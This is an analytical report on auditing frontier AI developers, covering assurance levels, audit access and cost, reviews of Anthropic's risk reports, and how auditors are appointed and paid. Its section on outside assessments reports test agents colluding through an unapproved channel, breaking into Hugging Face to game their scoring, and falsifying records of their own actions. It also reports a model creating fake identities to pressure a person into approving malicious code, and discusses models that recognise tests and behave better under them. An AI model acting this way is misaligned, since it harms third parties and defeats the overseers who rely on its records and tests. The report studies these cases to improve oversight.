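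|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible already |
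| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
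| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues made the forecasts for the two upper levels conditional on significant investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

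Checking the release claim requires an AAL-2 audit. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's written procedure and a limited set of documents about the release, and would accept most of its statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor would also examine decision records and compare them with logs and interviews. Brundage and colleagues give an almost identical finding as an example of an AAL-2 conclusion: the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment."

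Cost should not deter a government from asking for a deep audit. At $5 million a year, 20 years of auditing would cost $100 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of the campus planned at Paducah. The developer would also have to give up staff time and some secrecy, which it may mind more than the fee. The larger obstacle is that the deepest audits are not yet possible.

Brundage and colleagues suggest higher audit levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and public support creates such an incentive. A developer that volunteers for an audit and gets a bad result can often fix the problem quietly. If it would lose a federal site over the same result, it has far more reason to hide the problem. An audit that is adequate for a volunteer may therefore be too weak once an agency attaches land or money to the result.

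### Why the lower levels miss deliberate deception

Careless mistakes tend to leave contradictions in a company's records. If staff forget to test the final version of a model, the training logs will show a later date than the test logs, and an auditor who compares them will notice. A company that wants to hide the omission can change the dates, withhold one set of logs, or run the missing test afterwards and backdate it. An auditor who relies on the company's records may then find nothing wrong.

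Sampling has the same weakness. Suppose a company makes thousands of changes to its live systems each year and skips a required safety check on a fraction q of them. An auditor who picks n changes at random will find at least one breach with a probability of about

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the company skips 5 per cent of the checks, an auditor who samples 30 changes has a 79 per cent chance of finding a breach, and one who samples 60 has a 95 per cent chance. But the auditor picks the sample from a list the company provides. If the company leaves the unchecked changes off the list, the chance of finding one is zero, however large the sample. Auditors at AAL-2 have to assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

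An auditor can drop those assumptions only with evidence that the company did not prepare or could not easily alter. One source is compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its chips. If the chips did 100 units of work in a month and the declared training runs and customer traffic explain 92, the company has to account for the other 8. This would expose a large secret training run, but a small one could fall within the measurement error. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically hard to do well and expect auditors at lower levels to take the company's figures largely on trust. For AAL-4 they add unannounced inspections, bounties for whistleblowers, and destructive testing of sample chips to look for tampering. Even these measures could miss a dangerous act as small as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

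The lower levels still make deception harder. An AAL-2 auditor who reruns tests and reads the raw logs can catch a company that reports only its best scores. Separate interviews require more people to tell the same lie, and any of them may refuse. Brundage and colleagues say only that audits at these levels are less likely to detect fraud than error.

Officials could easily overestimate what a passed audit shows. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap" between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more modest job auditors do. A press release announcing that a developer had passed its safety audit would create the same misunderstanding unless it also stated that the auditor had assumed the company was honest.

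If a developer can reduce the chance of detection by hiding its shortfall, the most it would spend on meeting the standard to keep government support falls in proportion. A weak audit could therefore improve a careless developer but have little effect on a dishonest one.

### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. By December there had been more progress on access than on methods.

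In May, the British defence think tank RUSI published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of a taskforce on secure access. By September, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. In some cases they have since let assessors see internal data. As the Brookings title suggests, access alone is not evidence, because an auditor with every log still needs to know which results would show that a model is safe.

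Cotra wrote in September that researchers had no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But a good score could reflect either the model's real tendencies or training that taught it to do well on the benchmark, and it is hard to tell which. Cotra thinks outside groups have a valuable role in checking companies' safety commitments, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support.

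The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, also from September, is blunter, stating that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies selected. This is a fair description of the commercial market, but "entirely" goes too far because the American and British government institutes also test models. For an AAL-3 audit, Brundage and colleagues require funding from a source other than the audited company, white-box access to all of the company's models, and monitoring over several years. None of this looks likely to be standard practice by early 2027. The FRONTIER Act, which according to Broadband Breakfast would embed outside evaluators in frontier labs, would bring AAL-3 closer, but it is still a bill.

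The forecast for AAL-2 was about half right. A cooperative developer and a capable auditor could probably now complete an AAL-2 audit of a claim about procedure, such as the release claim. With the same access and budget, they could not be as confident about whether the model would resist human control. An agency imposing a condition today could reasonably require AAL-2 for records, security and decision-making, but for the models' behaviour it should ask auditors to report how uncertain they are.

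### Why conclusions expire

An official who leases land to a company in December wants to know about its current practices and models. A finding that the company followed its release procedure in March will still be true, but each month it becomes weaker evidence of what the company is doing and running now. Developers regularly change the filters and tools around a model, as xAI did with Grok 4. If a developer makes one material change every three months, a yearly audit with no updates describes the live system for only a quarter of the year.

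Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds. An auditor might write that a finding applies to a named version of the model, with a named filter at its current setting, as long as the model cannot run programs on outside computers. If the company replaces the filter, the finding lapses or drops to a lower status until someone reviews the change. They call this live certification. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

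Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Management structure and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters and model behaviour can change on any day, so Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring that records changes and alerts the auditor when a system departs from what the auditor approved. Companies should also give notice of planned changes, but the automatic alerts are important because a developer that wants to hide a change will not give notice.

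There is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds for what counts as material. A trigger that is too sensitive will keep a company that updates its product every week under permanent review, but if it is too loose, small changes can add up. Suppose a filter blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a review is required whenever an update lowers that figure by 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lower it by 1 point would never trigger a review, yet the share of dangerous requests that get through would double, from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. The agency can avoid this by measuring each change against the version that the auditor examined.

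Monitoring can show that a system has changed, but not how risky next year's models will be. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. For a 20-year lease, an agency would need to fund continuing audits and name an official to receive the monitoring alerts.

### Deep access and trade secrets

Deeper access makes an audit more reliable, but it also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets to more people. If a model's weights leaked through an auditor, the audit could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Some secrets are dangerous in themselves, such as the details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals on the audit team from seeing certain information, and privacy law restricts access to some datasets. Developers also worry that if they share an auditor with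 competitors, what its staff learn at one company may reach another.

The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare the model for the next round. Ideally, the auditor could run private tests on a model without being able to take its weights. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, might allow this. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in a trial of this kind, using OpenMined's PySyft software and NVIDIA chips. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, so it is weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier model.

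Auditors can use simpler methods in the meantime, and most of them already exist in other industries. All of them have drawbacks.

- The auditor can work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. The weights never leave the building, but the company may be able to see which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects.
- A small "clean team" can read the most sensitive material under a strict non-disclosure agreement, as happens when companies prepare to merge. The rest of the audit team has to rely on its judgement.
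- Different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that a leak by one of them exposes less. But risks that arise from how the parts interact are then easier to miss, which was the main reason for auditing the whole company.
- An AI system can summarise documents that are too sensitive to share directly. The auditor then has to trust the summary, and would have little reason to if the audited company supplied the AI system.

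A confidentiality agreement that covers model weights and weapons-related details protects everyone, but one that covers "all findings" lets the company suppress a bad result. A government that pays for or requires an audit should write its own right to the full findings into the contract before the auditor starts work.

Auditors may also be less candid if a company is free to withdraw their access. In a comment on the forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood wrote that being cut off by AI developers would set the group back but not threaten its existence. An auditor whose income depends on such access is in a weaker position. Making audits a condition of public support would help, because a company that shut its auditor out would lose that support.

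Some disputes over secrecy will remain, and the contract should provide a quick way to settle them. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation, so that an argument over one document does not delay the audit. In the release example, the company might say that the executive's sign-off contains trade secrets and refuse to show it. A mediator could read the document privately, remove the technical details and confirm the date and signature, which are all the auditor needs. If the company refused mediation too, the auditor should report that it could not confirm the claim because of the refusal.

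## What outside assessors have found at AI companies

A government that wants to support only safe developers needs audits that can distinguish them from unsafe ones. By late 2026, several developers had let outsiders examine their models, records and staff, which provided some evidence on whether audits can do this. Much of the detailed public record comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Much of METR's work concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

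The record is limited because the companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide would probably not have invited METR in. One of the earlier cases is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. It acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

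### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, with evidence, how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field as "very low". Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too small a sample and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

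METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but probably would not have done so on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk but had not shown it, so it would have passed an audit of the risk level and failed an audit of its reasoning. A government entering a 20-year lease should care more about the reasoning, because a company that reasons badly about a fairly safe model may reason just as badly about a dangerous one.

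Timing also helped METR. Its review came out in May, and some of the reassuring evidence existed only because customers had been using the model since its release. An auditor who had to decide before release would not have had that evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review probably improved the report, but that does not show that it made the model safer.

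According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used its next report, in August, to raise its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. METR's earlier reviews had dealt with sabotage and automated research, so nobody should have expected them to find the gap. But an official who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic several times might have assumed that someone was checking those classifiers.

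METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Reviewers who see only the company's own report can spot weak reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering what the company left out.

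The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that its research had sped up significantly because of AI, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

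The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so a reviewer checking only its accuracy might have passed it. Having read both versions, METR could see that the sentence gave a false impression of confidence. This is probably the best example so far of private access changing an assessor's conclusion.

The disagreement also had consequences under Anthropic's own rules. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two organizations' positions had moved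 closer, though the filing does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's review was part of its larger project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like" and said the aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

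METR studied how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. It used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause.

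This is careful work, but it would be hard to turn into a pass or a fail. Suppose a lease requires stronger security once a developer's progress has doubled in speed. The interval extends well above and well below 2, so Anthropic would fail if it had to show that its speedup was below 2, but pass if the auditor had to show that it was above 2. The agency would therefore need to decide before the audit starts who has the burden of proof.

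Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about it.

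A government could solve much of this problem by reading the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts that there would be no report without redactions, and thinks Congress should ask for the complete version. The redacted material is commercially valuable, so the agency would need good security, but governments already hold similar secrets for defence contractors.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. Dropping a check would be harder to fix afterwards than redacting a finding, because it leaves no original for an official with clearance to read. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, but a developer that could lose a federal site would be tempted to cancel whichever check worried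 it most, so an audit contract should treat a cancelled check as a refusal.

METR criticised the redactions even though it acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access to companies, which is some evidence of candour. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

AP (2026) summarised the assessment as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary leaves out that METR's estimate concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and that METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. News coverage of a passed audit would probably omit such qualifications too.

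### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and written reasoning.

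The assessors found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could get a better result. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the assessors saw were easy to notice, and they did not see the agents succeed in altering the underlying record for that week.

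A company's AI systems may have the motive and ability to edit its logs, a risk that auditors normally associate with staff. Before relying on a log, an auditor should therefore confirm that the agents it describes could not write to it. In October METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

The investigators also depended on models from OpenAI, the company they were investigating, to analyse the transcripts, because they had too little time to read everything themselves. At least one of these analyses seriously played down a malicious act. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The computing for the six days would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level.

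OpenAI redacted little of importance, except where the investigators noted it. The agreed scope limited the investigation more seriously. According to Greenblatt, it excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI said that agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

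An agency deciding whether to keep supporting OpenAI would have wanted answers to those excluded questions. Anthropic's assessment addressed its main question despite heavy redactions. The OpenAI investigation was mostly unredacted but covered only one week, so a count of redactions would have made it look like the more complete of the two.

### Assessments of how companies control their agents

METR's pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was the nearest thing to an organisation-level audit in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside each company could operate outside that company's control. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR reports that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

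An agency would need a common question and a common assessment period to compare several applicants for one site. The pilot covered only one kind of risk, though, so a company could have done well in it and still had poor defences against the theft of its model weights. Even an accurate account of March would also have needed an update before summer, because OpenAI's agents were using unapproved message boards by May, two months after the assessment period ended.

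Two narrower exercises produced more definite results. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and METR reported in March that he or she had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, according to Bot Mutiny, but METR has not verified this.

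The testers found weaknesses at both companies, so the exercises don't show which is safer. A longer list of flaws may only mean that the testers were more skilful or had better access. But each flaw is specific, so someone can check later whether the company fixed it. That is a useful result from one or two people working for three weeks. An agency could require applicants to undergo such an exercise, fix the flaws found and pay for a retest. The retest matters because the public currently has only OpenAI's word that it made the repairs.

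### Tests that miss what a model can do

Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model's abilities before releasing it. The British and American government institutes have found flaws at this stage, when the developer can fix them. A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may be capable of more than the testers managed to draw out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation.

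METR's tests of two Claude models show how limited pre-release testing can be. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, including to the model's visible reasoning. It ran a small number of tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the published summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. An assessor in this position can check whether the company's account is consistent, but must do so mostly with the company's own evidence.

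METR (2026) tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for the limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find the limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had noticed weaknesses, such as occasional misreadings of subtle instructions, and Anthropic had given it a little more evidence that the model's progress was roughly on trend.

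Even if a model had failed all 38 tasks, it might still have been able to solve up to about 7.6 per cent of similar tasks, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the 38 were a random sample. If solving one in fourteen such tasks were enough to do serious damage, failing all 38 would not be reassuring.

The chance of finding a dangerous ability also depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on any one try, a tester who gives it 10 tries has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. Someone who can make 1,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance, provided that failures have little consequence and successes are easy to recognise. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies can use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as the public uses. If this rough estimate is anywhere near right,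 a two-week test through the kind of access customers have could miss abilities that the company uses every day.

Testers can narrow this gap by using the company's best tools, running many attempts, and asking staff what the model has done for them. The eleven-week assessment at Anthropic came closer to this than either pre-release test did, since METR could also see scores for unreleased models. Results still depend on how much effort the auditor puts into drawing out the model's abilities, so an audit report should state how many attempts the auditor made and how much computing power it used. Without those figures, an agency can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

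### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. This is a serious problem for alignment tests, where the auditor wants to know what the model will do when nobody is checking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, raised test recognition as one of its concerns because it could weaken the alignment evidence Anthropic relied on.

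A simple calculation shows how recognition can reverse a comparison between two developers. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the auditor will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − r) × m.

Suppose developer A's model misbehaves in 5 per cent of situations it takes to be real and recognises 95 per cent of tests as tests. The auditor sees it misbehave in 0.25 per cent of tests. Developer B's model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations it takes to be real and recognises half the tests, so the auditor sees a rate of 0.5 per cent. The auditor would rank A's model as twice as safe as B's, although it is five times as likely to misbehave in use. Running more tests would make the observed rates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

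In the Hugging Face incident, however, the agents recognised that they were taking a test and still behaved badly, mostly to get a better score and because they expected an automatic scorer to catch them cheating. A model that recognises a test may therefore behave worse than it would in ordinary use, so an auditor can't assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the observed rate. The investigators could work out the agents' motives because OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning. Without it, an auditor would have seen the attack but might have mistaken an attempt to score well on a test for general hostility to people.

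More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognise, but they also carry risks. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a UK AI Security Institute test to pressure a real person into approving malicious code for a software project. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed important behaviour, but someone who had not agreed to take part had to deal with it. A sealed test environment would have avoided this, though the model might have recognised the test more easily.

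### What decisions the evidence could support

METR did not grade its work on the four-level AAL scale, so the levels below are estimates based on the access and time each team had. Most assessments covered one question, so even the higher estimates do not apply to the whole company.

| Assessment | Approximate level | What an agency could reasonably have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Below AAL-1 | Ask for a longer test |
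| Review of the February risk report | AAL-1, for one argument | Require better evidence before the next release |
| Misalignment review of the August report | Below AAL-1 | Ask for a review with access to the underlying evidence |
| Acceleration assessment and related August review | Close to AAL-2, for one question | Tighten security terms, after reading the unredacted version |
| Hugging Face investigation | AAL-2 evidence about one week; no level for the company | Suspend further support until a wider inquiry had finished |
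| Four-company pilot | Probably AAL-1, for one risk | Compare applicants on that risk only |
| Attacks on monitoring systems | AAL-2 access to a few systems | Require repairs and a retest |

None of these assessments could have justified granting support on safety grounds. An agency would need evidence that the developer had adequately reduced every serious risk the standard covers, and no team looked at more than a few. Evidence for refusing or suspending support is easier to get, because one bad enough finding can justify either. The Hugging Face investigation came closest to providing such evidence. It established that many of a developer's agents had attacked another company, but left open how much poor safeguards were to blame.

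The record therefore partly supports the premise. Assessors with good access found a misleading public claim, poor evidence for a correct conclusion, and security flaws that the companies had missed. They have not shown that they can rank developers by overall safety, and officials who tried to do so from published findings could easily rank a safer developer below a less safe one. Anthropic's reasoning has been criticised in public several times because the company let METR examine it. A developer that gave no assessor access would have a cleaner record, so an agency comparing applicants would have to put them all through the same examination before drawing conclusions from the results.

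## Who should audit, and who should pay

An agency that wants to put every applicant through the same examination needs a good auditor. The auditor must be competent enough to find out the truth about a developer's models and practices, and independent enough to have no reason to report anything else. It also needs the authority to obtain evidence the company would rather withhold and to ensure that a bad result has consequences.

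An auditor can be competent, independent or able to compel disclosure without being all three. A developer's own safety researchers know its models better than any outsider, but the developer pays their salaries. A federal judge is independent and can order a company to hand over documents, but few judges could tell whether a model had recognised a test. METR criticised Anthropic in public after eleven weeks inside the company, which suggests both competence and independence. But METR was there by invitation, and Anthropic could drop one of the planned checks.

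### The candidates

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Strong on model behaviour, less experience with company records | No shareholders, but they need developers' goodwill for access | None of their own |
| Commercial firms, such as accountants and security testers | Strong on records and security, mixed on frontier models | Weak if the client chooses and pays them | None of their own |
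| CAISI | Strong on national-security risks, but small | No clients, but it answers to an administration that promotes the industry | Has relied on voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong, with a large technical staff | No clients, but its government also courts AI investment | Has relied on voluntary agreements |
| Federally funded research centres | Strong on weapons and cyber risks | Few commercial ties, but each depends on a sponsoring agency | Borrowed from the sponsor |
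| Mixed teams | Potentially the best | Depends on who appoints the lead auditor | Strongest if a public body leads |

Skilled people are scarce everywhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, has 15 to 20. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI has far less funding. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British figure. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so that sum would have paid for ten audits at most, with nothing left for research.

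Auditors who are both competent and independent are also hard to hire, because many of the people who best understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Most of these companies were private when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so former employees could not easily sell their shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

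Federally funded research and development centres could ease the government's hiring problem. The ordinary federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000, well below what a frontier developer pays a good researcher. The centres, which include most of the national laboratories and several centres run by RAND and MITRE, work for the government under long-term contracts but employ their own staff. Procurement rules give them more access to sensitive data than ordinary contractors get and require them to stay free of conflicts of interest. ARI suggests that the government's AI examiners could work in a single body with a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. The laboratories already employ people with clearance to work on nuclear and biological weapons.

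Most national laboratories could have a conflict of interest as auditors, because the Department of Energy oversees them and is also a partner in the Ohio and Kentucky campuses. If one of these laboratories audited OpenAI for the Ohio site, it would be judging a project that the department itself had announced.

A mixed team of public and private auditors could divide the work by type. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. It splits an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the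 security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the model tests that need the deepest access, and that private firms do much of the work on governance, security and black-box testing. Their study describes how regimes divide audits between public bodies and private firms, but does not measure which division works best. It is reasonable evidence that governments rarely leave audits of dangerous, secretive industries entirely to the market, but only weak evidence that they are right to keep a public role.

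### A market with very few customers

Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for auditors to meet these limits. An auditor paid equally by each client needs at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent. If there are only five developers, even an auditor that worked for all of them would get 20 per cent of its income from each.

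Competition makes the dependence worse. If three auditors share five developers, at least one will have a single client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn money elsewhere. A big accounting firm could easily absorb the loss of a $5 million audit, but it might sell the same developer far more in tax advice and consulting.

Because there are so few frontier developers, it is easier for government to audit them itself. One common reason for handing inspections to private firms is that there are too many sites for officials to visit, and that doesn't yet apply here. Examining five developers at $5 million each would cost $25 million a year. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. At an assumed $300,000 each, 200 employees would cost $60 million a year, which is still small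 compared with the cost of one data centre.

### When the company hires its own auditor

Most proposals prohibit developers from tying an auditor's fee to the audit's result. This stops the crudest kind of bribery but leaves two other problems.

Letting developers choose their auditors can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors have different standards, and their chances of failing a borderline developer are 30, 60 and 90 per cent. If a public body picked one at random, the developer would fail 60 per cent of the time. If the developer picks, it will choose the most lenient and fail 30 per cent of the time.

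The other is the hope of further work. Let G be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, W the value of its licence and reputation, and s the chance that someone exposes a false report and the auditor loses both. An auditor that cares only about money, and expects a truthful bad report to cost it the client, will tell the truth if

s × W > G.

If a client is worth $3 million to an auditor and the auditor's licence is worth $20 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 15 per cent for the expected loss to outweigh the gain from keeping the client. A flaw in an AI model may not show for years, if ever, so without checks the real chance could be much lower. A government can raise the chance of exposure (s) by checking auditors' work, or lower the gain from keeping the client (G) by taking away the developer's power to rehire its auditor.

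### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in which the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The other 240 continued to do both.

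Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

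The old system had largely failed. Auditors' readings for particulates, the soot and dust in a plant's exhaust, clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, when the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so much of the change came from better incentives rather than better firms.

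The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

This experiment is the best available evidence that how a government appoints and pays auditors affects both what they report and how companies behave. But because the researchers changed several things at once, we don't know how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks or the higher fee.

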